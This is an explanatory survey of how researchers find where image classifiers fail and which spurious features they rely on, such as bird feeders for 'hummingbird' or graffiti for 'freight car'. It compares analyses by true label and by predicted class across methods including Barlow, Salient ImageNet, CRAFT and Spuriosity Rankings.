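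In a prediction group, the tree has to separate the classifier's wrong answers from its correct ones. This requires evidence that the classifier missed or underweighted. A network of the same design, trained on the same data, has probably missed much of that evidence too.

The prediction groups must still contain some evidence of error, because some of them produced rules. Part of that evidence may be the model's confidence. Weak activation of a unit that counts toward "ridgeback" lowers the ridgeback score, and predictions with low scores are usually wrong more often. This would also fit the many rules about low activation.

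A similar pattern appears in newer work on CLIP, a 2021 model that matches pictures to text. *FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses CLIP's activations as 49,152 units, few of which are active at once. Of the 1,000 units most often active in correctly classified images, 703 responded mainly to particular classes. For ordinary misclassified images, the number was 586. This count pooled the classes, so it can't be used to support one grouping over the other.

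The variety of false alarms could also explain the gap in Barlow's results. Missed ridgebacks are all photographs of one breed, but the false alarms for ridgeback may show a dozen other breeds, each with its own distinguishing feature. A tree with one split can use only one of those features. Increasing the depth from one to three raised the share of usable rules in the standard model's prediction groups from 21.1% to 64.9%, as expected if those groups contain several kinds of error. Repeating the experiment with features from a stronger and differently trained network would help to decide between the explanations. If the gap comes from missing evidence, richer features should narrow it even at depth one.

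### Better scores and more useful explanations

A high ALER means that a tree concentrates errors in some leaves, but it doesn't guarantee that people can learn anything from those leaves. Two label groups for the standard model illustrate this.

The model missed 10.7% of baseballs. In the leaf where a unit for the stitch pattern had a low activation, it missed 30.3%, and that leaf held 97% of the errors. The error rate in the other leaves was about 0.5%. The ALER is 19 percentage points above the base rate, one of the largest gains in the appendix. Unsurprisingly, a baseball is harder to recognize when its stitches are hard to see, and the remedy is unclear if the ball is far away.

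For monasteries, the gain is only 4 points. The model missed 63% of those with little greenery and about 32% of the others, and the low-greenery leaf held 35% of the errors. The rule is weaker by Barlow's measure, but it describes a problem that an engineer might not have suspected and could act on by collecting pictures of monasteries in towns or deserts.

A good score doesn't guarantee that the images in a leaf share a feature that people can name. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection to evaluations that look only at error rates or group sizes. A random sample of misclassified images has an error rate of 100%, even if no single description fits the images. Barlow partly avoids this problem because every image in a leaf satisfies the same rule and correctly classified images stay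 in. But the rule doesn't help if nobody can tell what the unit responds to.

Singla and colleagues asked 312 crowd workers to describe 1,200 feature visualizations, half from label groups and half from prediction groups, and to rate how easy each was to describe and how confident they were. For more than 800 of the visualizations, both average ratings were above the midpoint of the scale. Workers sometimes gave very different descriptions of the same unit. For example, the appendix lists one unit from the scuba diver group as easy to describe, but workers' answers included "tube or human", "glowing faces" and "monkey-like". The paper doesn't break the ratings down by grouping, so they don't show whether the better-scoring label trees were also easier to understand.

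### The study with practitioners

Singla and colleagues also held one-hour sessions with 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft. Each looked at depth-two trees for two groups of images and imagined preparing the robust ResNet-50 for release. Ten could describe the features in both of their groups, and the other four could do so in only one. Those four struggled with units that seemed to respond to two things at once, such as sky and wires, or couldn't see how an image's appearance related to the unit's activation.

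Participants most often proposed collecting more data to fix the errors. One participant, looking at tiger cats, wanted to check whether most of the training images had green backgrounds and, if so, add more varied images. Another thought that a feature in the seat belt group was detecting hair.

The study suggests that engineers can get ideas from such trees, but it didn't compare the groupings. Eleven of the 14 participants saw a label group first, and the researchers had picked the first groups because crowd workers found their features easy to describe. The participants didn't retrain the model, so nobody knows which of their proposals would have reduced the errors.

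### Training images and borrowed features

Barlow's ImageNet rules describe errors on training images. Singla and colleagues used training images because each class has about 1,300 of them but only 50 validation images. At the purse class's base error rate, 50 images would contain about 15 errors, and a leaf with four of them would pass the coverage threshold. But the classifier had already learned from the training images and their labels, so the errors are only those that remained after training. The classifier may fail more often on new photographs, or for other reasons.

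A later paper, *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023), used a separate model to tag each image with words, then searched within each true class for combinations of tags with unusually low accuracy. One classifier recognized 82% of foxes but only 48% of those in dry grass. *PRIME* also tested the same combinations on images not used in the search, which the earlier method had not done, and accuracy was low there too. The results agreed more closely when the search required a larger drop in accuracy and more images per combination.

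Another weakness is that the features come from a different model, and the standard classifier may not use similar ones. Singla and colleagues name causal tests as future work.

### Later tests and newer methods

Plumb and colleagues tested Barlow on classifiers with known faults. They generated pictures of simple shapes and trained networks to detect squares. They mislabeled every training picture that had a certain combination of attributes, such as an orange striped square with text on a speckled background, so the networks learned to fail on such pictures. Barlow and three other methods then searched a label group made up of correctly labeled test pictures that all contained a square.

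Across 100 of these setups, Barlow found 43% of the planted faults, while the other methods found between 64% and 88%. Only about 3% of the faults it reported were wrong. On COCO photographs with faults planted in the same way, Barlow found 9%, again the lowest of the four methods, and the best found 48%. PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues designed themselves, performed best in both tests.

In a tuning run on the synthetic pictures, Barlow found 7% of the faults at a tree depth of 3, the limit that Singla and colleagues set for readability, and 48% at a depth of 11. Shallow trees are at a disadvantage on the synthetic test because each planted fault combined five to seven attributes, while a path through a depth-3 tree has at most three conditions. This mismatch can't explain the result on COCO, where one or two kinds of object defined each fault. Plumb and colleagues also found that Barlow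 and the other method that took features from an outside network were more sensitive to which attributes defined a fault. However, they planted the faults using wrong training labels, and faults that arise naturally may be easier or harder to find.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids borrowed features by requiring a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named attributes such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" and then predicts the class from those attributes. For the errors in each true class, on images held out from training, the method measures how much overwriting each attribute would shift the predicted class. It then clusters the errors by the attributes that matter most. Since the class prediction depends on these attributes, the explanation refers to something the model uses, but the method can't be applied to an ordinary ResNet-50 without rebuilding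 the network.

Other recent work also starts from the true class. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), a study of medical images, defines an "error attribute" as one associated with a much higher error rate among images with the same true label. None of these later studies compared label groups with prediction groups, and nobody seems to have repeated that comparison on newer classifiers. The evidence that label groups give better trees therefore still comes from two ResNet-50s and one set of features.

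## What can all the images given a predicted class show that errors alone cannot?

Barlow can find a feature only if the classifier makes mistakes. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, object that a model might classify every image correctly by relying on something in the background, which would leave no failures to explain. Sahil Singla had also led the work on Barlow.

The objection follows from the definition of mutual information. Knowing a feature can't remove more uncertainty about error than there was to begin with, so $I(f;E)$ is at most $H(E)$, which is zero in any label group or prediction group without errors. $H(E)$ is also small when the model is very accurate. In one of Singla and Feizi's examples, a standard ResNet-50 recognized 95.4% of drakes (male ducks), so no feature could have more than 0.27 bits of mutual information with error. Yet the model's accuracy fell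 by more than 40 percentage points when they added noise to spurious regions such as the water.

Their alternative is to take all the images that a model assigned to a class, correctly or not, and find the features that added most to that class's score.

### Feature importance

As in Barlow, the features are the last 2,048 units of a robust ResNet-50, and each class score is a weighted sum of their activations plus a constant. Singla and Feizi define the importance of unit $j$ for class $i$ as

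$$IV_{i,j}=\bar r_j(i)\,w_{i,j},$$

where $\bar r_j(i)$ is the unit's mean activation over the training images that the robust model predicted as $i$, and $w_{i,j}$ is the weight from the unit to the score for $i$.

Here is an invented example with four units and the class "cat":

| Unit responds to | Mean activation in cat's prediction group | Weight to the cat score | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
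| Pointed ears | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Sofa | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Whiskers | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Grass | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

The sofa's weight is half as large as the whiskers', but the sofa ranks higher because its unit is more active in these images. The four importances add up to 3.4, the group's average cat score without the constant. The calculation doesn't use the true labels, so the sofa would rank second whether the model was right about all of these images or wrong about a third of them.

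A feature can have high importance without deciding any prediction. The model predicts the class with the highest score, so if the sofa unit adds as much to the dog score as to the cat score, it doesn't favor cats over dogs.

### Which features did people judge to be spurious?

Singla and Feizi call a feature a **core feature** if it is always part of the object that the class names, and a **spurious feature** if it tends to appear with the object but isn't part of it. Someone has to look at each feature to tell which it is. Singla and Feizi picked 232 ImageNet classes from among the easiest and hardest for various models and took the five most important units for each, giving 1,160 class-feature pairs.

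For each pair, crowd workers saw the five images that most activated the unit among those predicted as the class. They also saw heatmaps and altered images of the kinds Barlow uses, and a description of the class with example pictures. Five workers judged whether the highlighted attribute belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority decided.

The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one spurious feature. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five features were spurious. Features ranked fourth or fifth were spurious more often than those ranked higher, so checking the next few units on each list would probably have revealed more.

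*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the study to all 1,000 classes. Workers judged 630 of the 5,000 pairs (12.6%) spurious, and 357 classes had at least one spurious pair. The share in the first study was 13.8%, so its focus on unusually easy and hard classes doesn't seem to have skewed the result much.

The same unit can be core for one class and spurious for another. A unit that probably responds to mountains was spurious for "marmot" and "ski" but core for "volcano". A spurious feature can also be useful. A flame isn't part of a matchstick, but when it is so bright that the stick is invisible, it is good evidence that the picture contains a matchstick.

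### From predicted images to labeled images

Singla and Feizi first worked with prediction groups, then switched to label groups to build a dataset that marks core and spurious regions. For each pair of class and unit, they kept the 65 training images labeled as that class that activated the unit most, or 5% of the 1,300 a class usually has.

Workers viewed the five highest and five lowest of each unit's 65 images to check whether the unit still highlighted the same thing. For 152 of the 160 spurious features (95%), a majority saw the same attribute in both sets. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi repeated the check with the top 260 images for each pair, and workers again agreed in about 95% of cases. But most of those pairs were core features, for which agreement was 96.5%. Agreement was 86.8% for spurious features, so 83 of the 630 spurious pairs failed the check.

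Both checks compare labeled images only with other labeled images. To justify the switch, the second paper argues that a model learns to associate an attribute with a class only if many training images with that label contain it. That is plausible, and there is some evidence that the choice of units didn't depend on the grouping. Neuhaus and colleagues examined this method and noted that the five most important units are the same whether one averages over labeled or predicted images.

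Switching from prediction groups to label groups removes every image that has the feature but lacks the object. If a model classifies an empty bird feeder as a hummingbird, the image belongs to the hummingbird prediction group but not the label group. The label group can therefore show whether the model can recognize a hummingbird without a feeder, but not whether a feeder alone is enough for it to predict "hummingbird".

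### CRAFT and the astronaut with a "shovel"

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) explain each class using all the images that the model assigned to it. They group images by prediction because they want to understand the model, whereas the true labels describe how people sorted the images. They warn that an analyst who keeps only the correctly classified images may miss biases and failures.

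CRAFT cuts the collected images into crops and records the activations that each crop produces in one layer of the network. It then looks for a small set of patterns, which they call concepts, that can be added together to approximate all of these activations. If $A$ is the table of activations, with a row for each crop, the method finds

$$A\approx UW^{\mathsf T},\qquad U\ge 0,\; W\ge 0,$$

where $W$ holds the concepts and $U$ records how much of each concept is in each crop. Because no amount can be negative, a crop might be described as a lot of dirt and a little trouser leg, but never as "dirt minus sky". To find out which concepts matter, CRAFT randomly turns their amounts up and down and measures how much of the resulting variation in the model's output is due to each.

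The CRAFT paper opens with a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a ResNet-50 classified as "shovel". An ordinary heatmap shows which parts of the picture influenced the prediction but not which concepts the model detected there. CRAFT traced the prediction mainly to two concepts, dirt and ski pants. Both are common in ImageNet's shovel pictures, where people in winter clothes clear snow from their driveways.

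*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) includes a similar case, in which a model classified a jay as a little blue heron. The method's explanation included the phrase "wetland habitat", and most of the training images of little blue herons show wetlands. In both cases, the scenery typical of the predicted class explains the mistake. An analyst who compared the jay only with other jays could learn that the wetland was unusual for a jay, but not why the model predicted little blue heron.

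The astronaut example is weaker evidence for including errors than it first appears. If dirt and ski pants are common in real shovel pictures, CRAFT could probably have learned these concepts from correctly classified images and then applied them to the astronaut. Fel and colleagues compared CRAFT with other explanation methods, but those tests don't show how much the choice of images affected the results.

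The tests had mixed results. People studied a model's predictions along with explanations, then tried to guess its predictions for new images. The score was their accuracy divided by that of people who had seen no explanations. CRAFT scored 1.53 for a model that separated huskies from wolves using a biased cue, and 1.15 for one that classified leaves. It scored only 0.87 for red foxes and kit foxes, the test designed around complicated failures, so seeing which concepts drive a class did not help people predict where this model would go wrong. None of the other methods beat the baseline on that test either.

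### What correct images leave out

The earlier "A or B" and "A and B" classifiers, where A is the object and B is the background, show what an analyst misses by looking only at correctly classified images.

| Share of images that contain B | "A or B" | "A and B" |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 images | 50% | 50% |
| All images with the object | 50% | 50% |
| Correct "yes" answers | 50% | 100% |
| All "yes" answers | 67% | 100% |

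For "A or B", the background is no more common among the correct answers than elsewhere, so they give the analyst no reason to suspect it, and the evidence is in the false alarms. For "A and B", every correct answer contains the background, but the analyst would find that suspicious only if they also knew that half of the images with the object lack it.

Correctly classified images can point to a background that the model needs in order to predict the class, provided that the analyst compares them with all the images that have that true label. They don't reveal a background that leads the model to predict the class when the object is absent. Adding the images wrongly given that class helps reveal such backgrounds. But in real data, a feature can be common among the images given a predicted class only because it often appears with the object, as dog collars did with ridgebacks.

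Correctly classified images are still useful for finding out what a model relies on when it is right. For example, the model classified almost all of the drakes correctly, and feature importance would have identified the water as important even if the model had classified them all correctly.

### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

All the images given a predicted class still include only the kinds of pictures in the dataset, so Neuhaus and colleagues looked outside ImageNet for pictures of feeders without hummingbirds. They call a spurious feature harmful if it alone can make the model predict the class.

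They started with the training images *labeled* as a class and the same products of activation and weight that Singla and Feizi had averaged, but applied principal component analysis to find the combinations of units whose contributions vary most from image to image. Each component contributes an amount to an image's class score, and these amounts plus a constant add up to the whole score.

The difference matters for features that appear in only some of the images. Suppose a bird feeder adds 8 points to the hummingbird score in 15% of the images and nothing in the rest, while wings add 3 points in every image. The feeder's average contribution is only 1.2 points, but it has a standard deviation of about 2.9, while the wings' contribution doesn't vary. In Neuhaus and colleagues' comparison on the same robust network, their top five components for "hummingbird" included the feeder, but the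 five most important single units did not. Those units are the same for either grouping, so the grouping can't explain the difference between the two lists.

For each class, the researchers took 128 components and, for each one, altered a plain gray image to strengthen it. They kept the ten components whose generated images the model assigned to the class most confidently. A researcher then marked a component as spurious if its generated image mainly showed something other than the class object and the training images and heatmaps agreed. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 230 classes remained.

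They then looked for real photographs. They sorted the nine million pictures in OpenImages, a public collection, by how strongly each activated a component. From the top of each list, they picked pictures that four different ImageNet models all assigned to the class even though the class object wasn't in them. They found 179 such pictures for "freight car", all showing graffiti, and 77 for "hummingbird". Many of the hummingbird pictures showed red flowers, so they also searched Flickr for feeders. In effect, they were looking through the prediction group of a much larger collection.

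These pictures prove that the fault exists, but not how common it is, because the models' mistakes were a condition for choosing them.

### Why the same feature helps and harms

Every image in hummingbird's label group shows a hummingbird, so anything that raises the hummingbird score can only help the model classify those images correctly, although the same increase can only hurt on images outside the group.

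Suppose a feeder adds 3 points to a model's hummingbird score. In a blurry photograph of a hummingbird, the bird contributes 2 points and the strongest competing class scores 4. The model misclassifies the photograph without a feeder, but with one it correctly predicts "hummingbird", 5 to 4. In a photograph of a bee at a feeder, the feeder alone gives "hummingbird" 3 points, so if "bee" scores only 2, the model predicts "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues show real photographs of bees on feeders that all four models classified as hummingbirds.

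An analyst who searched hummingbird's label group for features linked with error would find that feeders were associated with fewer mistakes, if they had any association. Whether the errors that feeders cause appear in hummingbird's prediction group depends on which other images the test set contains. Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish two cases. In the first, the feature is also common in another class. Water jets appear in many pictures of fountains, though they are more common with fireboats, and many images of fountains with a jet are classified as "fireboat". These errors appear among fireboat's false alarms on an ordinary test set. In the second, the feature belongs to no ImageNet class. Graffiti on a wall is an example, so the errors it causes in "freight car" can stay hidden, as can the errors caused by feeders.

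They also removed whatever each flagged component added to the class score, while keeping whatever it subtracted. The robust model's test accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. They attribute several of the new errors to classes such as "puck", where the object is often not visible in the cropped test image and the model had been relying on the surroundings to get the class right.

To compare models, they built a dataset called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 pictures for each of 100 spurious features, none of which shows the class object. For each class, they measured how often a model gives a real test image of the class a higher probability than one of these pictures. This is the AUC, which is 1 for a model that always ranks the real image higher and 0.5 for one that can't tell the difference. The results are for models from 2023 or earlier:

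| Model | Trained on | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |

The robust model ranked the picture without the object higher in about 37% of comparisons. Its low score is partly due to selection, because the robust model was one of four used to choose the pictures, and a picture could enter the dataset only if at least two of them got it wrong. The gain from ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, is probably due to its separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, since a model trained on them learns to distinguish a feeder from a hummingbird.

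### Importance does not identify the mistakes

Explaining everything that a model assigned to a class has a cost, which is that the explanation doesn't say which of the assignments were wrong. In the cat example, the sofa had an importance of 1.2. Suppose the group holds 80 cats and 30 other animals. The sofa might add 1.2 points on average to both kinds of image. Or it might add 0.9 points for the cats and 2.0 for the others, which also averages 1.2:

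$$\frac{80\times 0.9+30\times 2.0}{110}=1.2.$$

Sofas are worth investigating to reduce false alarms in the second case, but not in the first. You need the true labels to tell the two cases apart. The images predicted as cats also exclude the cats the model missed, so a feature that causes those misses may not show up.

### The same choice with sparse autoencoders

Much of the work on visual features in 2025 and 2026 uses sparse autoencoders like the one Ma and colleagues trained on CLIP. Researchers still have to choose which images to measure a unit's activity on, and several recent studies did not use the prediction group.

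Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, average each unit's activation over all the images labeled as a class. They report that about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on beaches and only 15% are underwater. Like Singla and Feizi, they object to methods that start from failures, though their reason is that a test set without counterexamples can't reveal the bias. Grouping by label suits their aim of describing the dataset. It shows that a model could have learned "beach" as a sign of "turtle", but not that any particular model did.

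In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) train a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but imitates the network's computation. They use its weights to estimate how strongly one unit influences another, then count how often the two are active together in images of the class. If the influence is strong but the units are rarely active together, they call the feature spurious. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, this method again found bird feeders for "hummingbird" and graffiti for "freight car", without using any errors.

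Chen and colleagues call a feature "causal" if it has a strong influence and often appears with the class. However, a beach in three quarters of the turtle pictures could easily be mislabeled as causal under this rule. The method is suited to features like the feeder, which is visible in a minority of the images.

Other studies don't group images by class. *BlueGlass* (2025) examined Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects in pictures, by looking at what activated each unit most. One unit responded to hands, and the model tended to report a knife or a cell phone where that unit was active, even in some pictures where the object was missing or hard to see. This is the same problem as the bird feeder, although the evidence is only a handful of examples.

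Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked image patches from the whole test set of an aircraft classifier, whatever their true or predicted class. Sharma then blurred the area around the patches that most activated eight chosen units and measured how much the probability fell for the true class and for the class the model had originally predicted. The two drops can differ only if the original prediction was wrong. They averaged 0.321 and 0.322, so the model must have correctly classified nearly all of the images that affected these averages, as expected from a classifier with 92.2% accuracy. The results help explain how the model recognizes aircraft but provide little evidence about why it confuses them.

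Ma and colleagues trained a second network to predict from sparse-autoencoder units whether CLIP's answer was wrong. On ImageNet, this network gave a wrong answer a higher error score than a correct one in about 81% of comparisons. Some of the errors were on images that the researchers had deliberately corrupted or attacked, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary mistakes alone. Such a network could flag likely mistakes in a prediction group before anyone has labeled the images, but training it requires other images whose true labels are known.

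## What is gained by comparing errors only within a true class?

Grouping images by true label compares the cats a classifier missed only with the cats it recognized, so any difference between the two sets can't be one between cats and other animals.

Pooling the classes removes this protection. In the example with 250 images, the model misclassified 60% of the foxes, 20% of the cats and 15% of the dogs. Suppose that being in a forest doesn't affect these rates, but that 40 of the 50 foxes are in a forest, along with 20 of the 100 cats and 20 of the 100 dogs. We would expect 31 errors among the 80 forest images (39%) and 34 among the other 170 (20%). The rate is about twice as high for forest images only because foxes are hard to classify and often appear in forests. Within each label group, the expected error rate is the same for forest images as for the others.

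*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) uses this property to filter out useless explanations. A captioning model describes the missed images of a class, and a program extracts the most common keywords from the captions. CLIP then measures how much better each keyword fits the missed images than the recognized images of the same class. For a model that had trouble with waterbirds on land, "bamboo", a sign of a land background, scored 2.85, while "bird" and "species" scored close to zero because they fit both sets about equally well.

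The chest X-ray study *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* also compares errors with correct images of the same class, "to avoid capturing class-specific patterns". In one test, the researchers created a fault by flipping some of the training labels of frontal X-rays. A search through the whole test set returned only the word "normal". The within-class search returned "portable", which in practice indicates a frontal X-ray. But the within-class search also clustered the images first, so the class restriction may not explain all of the improvement.

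### Failure directions

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, built a method on the within-class comparison. Their main example is a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs of celebrities into "old" and "young". Its training set had four times as many old men as old women and four times as many young women as young men, so gender was a useful but unreliable clue to age. The method works like this:

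1. Run the classifier on labeled images that it didn't train on, and mark each answer as correct or incorrect.
2. Use CLIP to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. CLIP also turns captions into embeddings, which can be compared directly with those of images.
3. For each true class, train a linear support vector machine (SVM) to separate the correct images from the incorrect ones. An SVM of this kind divides the space of embeddings with a flat boundary.
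4. Sort new images of the class by which side of the boundary they are on and how far they are from it, and look at both extremes.
5. Score a list of candidate captions in the same way.

For an image with embedding $x$, the SVM computes

$$h(x)=w^{\mathsf T}x+b,$$

which should be positive for images that the classifier gets right and negative for its errors. The vector $w$ points from hard images toward easy ones. To score a caption, Jain and colleagues first subtract the embedding $r$ of a general caption, such as "a photo of a person", from the embedding $c$ of a more specific one. They then apply $h$ to $(c-r)/\lVert c-r\rVert$, so the score reflects only what the specific caption adds.

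The SVM's accuracy on images it was not trained on shows how consistent the classifier's errors are. If the errors have nothing in common that a flat boundary can capture, the SVM will do little better than chance.

Like Barlow, this method takes its features from another network. Jain and colleagues tried the classifier's own features, but the classifier had fitted its training images perfectly, so the SVM marked all of them as correct. Features from another ImageNet network worked almost as well as CLIP's but couldn't be used to produce captions. Konforti and colleagues warn that an explanation from an outside model may also reflect that model's biases.

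### Old women, young men and beavers

Old women and young men made up 33% of the face dataset but 89% of the images that the SVMs flagged as likely errors. This comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the two groups also accounted for most of the classifier's actual errors, about 70% when estimated from the accuracy for each subgroup. Their share of the flagged images was still higher than their share of the errors, as one would hope from a method that looks for a shared pattern.

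The captions are harder to interpret. For the class "old", the three captions with the hardest scores all began "a photo of a young woman", followed by details such as heavy makeup. These captions combine gender with youth, and a classifier is unsurprisingly more likely to miss an old person who looks young. Restricting the search to one true class means that all the images share a label, but some faces can still be more typical of that label than others.

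Jain and colleagues also tested the method on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 20 broad classes of five subclasses each. They removed 75% of the training images of one subclass in each broad class, for example beavers in "aquatic mammals". The caption that named the rare subclass ranked as the hardest for 80% of the broad classes and in the top two for 95%. Random guessing would give 20% and 40%, since each list had only five captions. The researchers chose the subclasses on which an earlier model did worst, which probably made them easier to find.

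Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) later got less favorable results in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, where they applied the method to a vision transformer that had to recognize celebrities as "person". The model failed on 5.6% of all faces but on 69% of women wearing hats. The method's description correctly mentioned a hat but not gender. The images it flagged also overlapped little with the five worst subgroups, each of which combined a hat with another attribute. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only the most prominent failure in each class.

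### Did retraining help?

If the flagged images show a real weakness, giving them more weight in training should reduce it. Jain and colleagues doubled the weight of the flagged training faces and retrained the age classifier. For comparison, they also tried doubling the weight of every image of an old woman or young man, using the dataset's gender labels.

| Accuracy | Old women | Young men | Old men | Young women | Overall |
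|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.2% | 56.8% | 90.4% | 91.5% | 79.5% |
| Double weight for flagged faces | 56.8% | 59.0% | 90.1% | 90.3% | 79.6% |
| Double weight by gender label | 56.9% | 60.0% | 87.2% | 89.6% | 79.7% |

The SVMs did nearly as well as the gender labels without using them, which suggests the diagnosis was good. But doubling the weights was a weak remedy. Both gains were small, and old women remained more than 30 percentage points behind old men.

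For CIFAR-100, adding the 100 new images per broad class that the SVM scored as hardest raised accuracy on the rare subclasses more than adding 100 chosen at random or by the classifier's low confidence. Overall accuracy rose from 69.6% to 72.0% with the SVM's selection, compared with 71.2% for random images.

They also generated pictures from the hard captions, such as "a photo of a white cat on the grass", and used them to retrain the last layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Accuracy on real images resembling the captions improved more than it did with generic generated pictures, but overall accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.8%. They used CLIP to identify the real images that resembled the captions, so the test depended on the same model that had helped to find the weakness.

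### Comparing models on the same images

A label group contains the same images whichever model is tested. The images in a prediction group can change with the model, which can make two models look different even when they make the same false alarms.

In an earlier example, 40 of the 100 cats stood on snow, and the model missed 16 of them. Suppose that 12 of its 30 false alarms for cat were also on snow. Its prediction group then has 36 snowy images, of which 12 (33%) are errors. A second model gives the same answers except that it recognizes all 40 snowy cats. Its prediction group has 52 snowy images, so the error rate on snow falls to 23%, even though the model still mistakes the same 12 snowy dogs and foxes for cats. The label group shows the real change, since the miss rate for snowy cats falls from 40% to zero. A fair comparison of false alarms would count them over a fixed set of dogs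 and foxes.

Models with similar overall scores can have different prediction groups. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) compares five older classifiers on pictures of dogs. All five correctly classified the same majority of images, but on the rest, two models with identical average precision rarely made the same predictions.

The largest comparison on fixed images is *ImageNet-X*, by Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023). Annotators compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with three typical images of its class and marked which of 16 factors differed, such as pose, lighting or texture. "Smaller" therefore means small for a teapot or small for a whale, depending on the class. The researchers then evaluated 2,200 models using

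$$\text{error ratio}=\frac{\text{error rate on images with the factor}}{\text{error rate on all images}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the factor is not linked to error. Models with different designs, training methods and amounts of data had similar weaknesses. A vision transformer with 84% accuracy had its highest ratios, between 2.02 and 2.11, for unusual texture, an object blocking the view and an unusual subcategory such as a different breed.

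Keeping the images fixed also lets researchers see small side effects of a change in training. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained versions of a ResNet-50 with increasingly strong random color changes, the models did better on images with unusual colors but worse on images with unusual poses.

Most of these ratios, however, pool the classes, so the problem with the forest could recur. If hard classes contain more images with unusual textures, texture will have a high ratio even if it causes no errors within any class. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also computed ratios for 17 broad categories and found that the transformer's errors on dogs were associated with breed and with other objects in the picture, while its errors on snakes were associated with blocked views. But "dog" covers more than a hundred ImageNet classes, so even these ratios mix easy and hard ones. The typical images came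 from a ResNet-50's most confident correct answers, so "unusual" partly reflects what was difficult for that network.

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, stay within single classes. They take the spurious features that crowd workers had already identified across ImageNet and rank the images of each affected class by how strongly they show those features. The score of image $x$ in class $c$ is

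$$\frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i\in S(c)}\frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}},$$

where $S(c)$ is the set of spurious features for the class, $r_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are its mean and standard deviation in the class. An otter in rippling water scores high and an otter on land scores low. The "spurious gap" is the accuracy on the ten highest-scoring validation images minus the accuracy on the ten lowest.

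All 89 models in the study did worse when the spurious features were absent, by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points on average. The gaps varied 3.1 times as much between classes as between models, and the average correlation between two models' gaps was 0.69. Wang and colleagues conclude that such biases depend more on the training data than on the training method. The models' gaps also agree partly because every model was tested on the same ten images at each end, so a single image that they all get wrong moves the gap for its class by ten points in every model.

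They then retrained the last layer of five models on the 100 lowest-scoring training images from each class. The average gap shrank by 10 to 20 points, to below 5, while overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on randomly chosen images of the same classes did not close the gap.

These models all date from 2023 or earlier, and the closest newer evidence comes from a different task. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines models that answer questions about pictures. Any two of those models both failed on about a third of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. When both failed, GPT-5 assigned the two failures to the same category 71% to 76% of the time. Some of that agreement could be chance if a few categories cover most failures.

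### Where the misses went

The cost of using a label group is that it treats every wrong answer alike and leaves out all images of other classes. The age classifier shows what can go missing. Suppose it classifies 1,000 old women, 1,000 old men, 1,000 young women and 1,000 young men with the original accuracies given above:

| Group | Error rate for women | Error rate for men |
|---|---|---|
| Label group "old" | 45.8% | 9.6% |
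| Label group "young" | 8.5% | 43.2% |
| Prediction group "young" | 33.4% | 14.5% |

The model classifies 458 old women as young. They make up a third of the women it classifies as young and 83% of its false alarms for "young". Because their true label is "old", someone who studied only the faces labeled "young" would miss these errors and find that the model performs well on women.

Jain and colleagues looked within both label groups at chest X-rays taken from front to back, as is often done when patients are too ill to stand. For effusion, a buildup of fluid around the lungs, the SVMs scored these X-rays as hard among patients without the condition and easy among patients with it. This suggests that taking the X-ray this way makes the model more likely to predict effusion.

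When there are many classes, a model can assign a misclassified image to any of the other classes. On average, the models that Wang and colleagues tested were 54 percentage points less accurate on images labeled "car wheel" when the spurious feature, the body of a car, was prominent. This kind of reversed gap, with lower accuracy when the spurious feature is prominent, occurred in 15.7% of the classes. Comparing images within the "car wheel" label shows that car bodies are associated with errors, but finding out whether the models predicted one of ImageNet's car classes requires the predicted labels.

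*Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) gives a more recent example, from images that record many wavelengths of light at each pixel. All ten models misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, and 83% of the resulting wrong answers mislabeled pixels of one particular class as one other class. The reverse error was rare. Grouping by true label would show that the first class was difficult, but not that nearly all of these errors gave the same wrong label.

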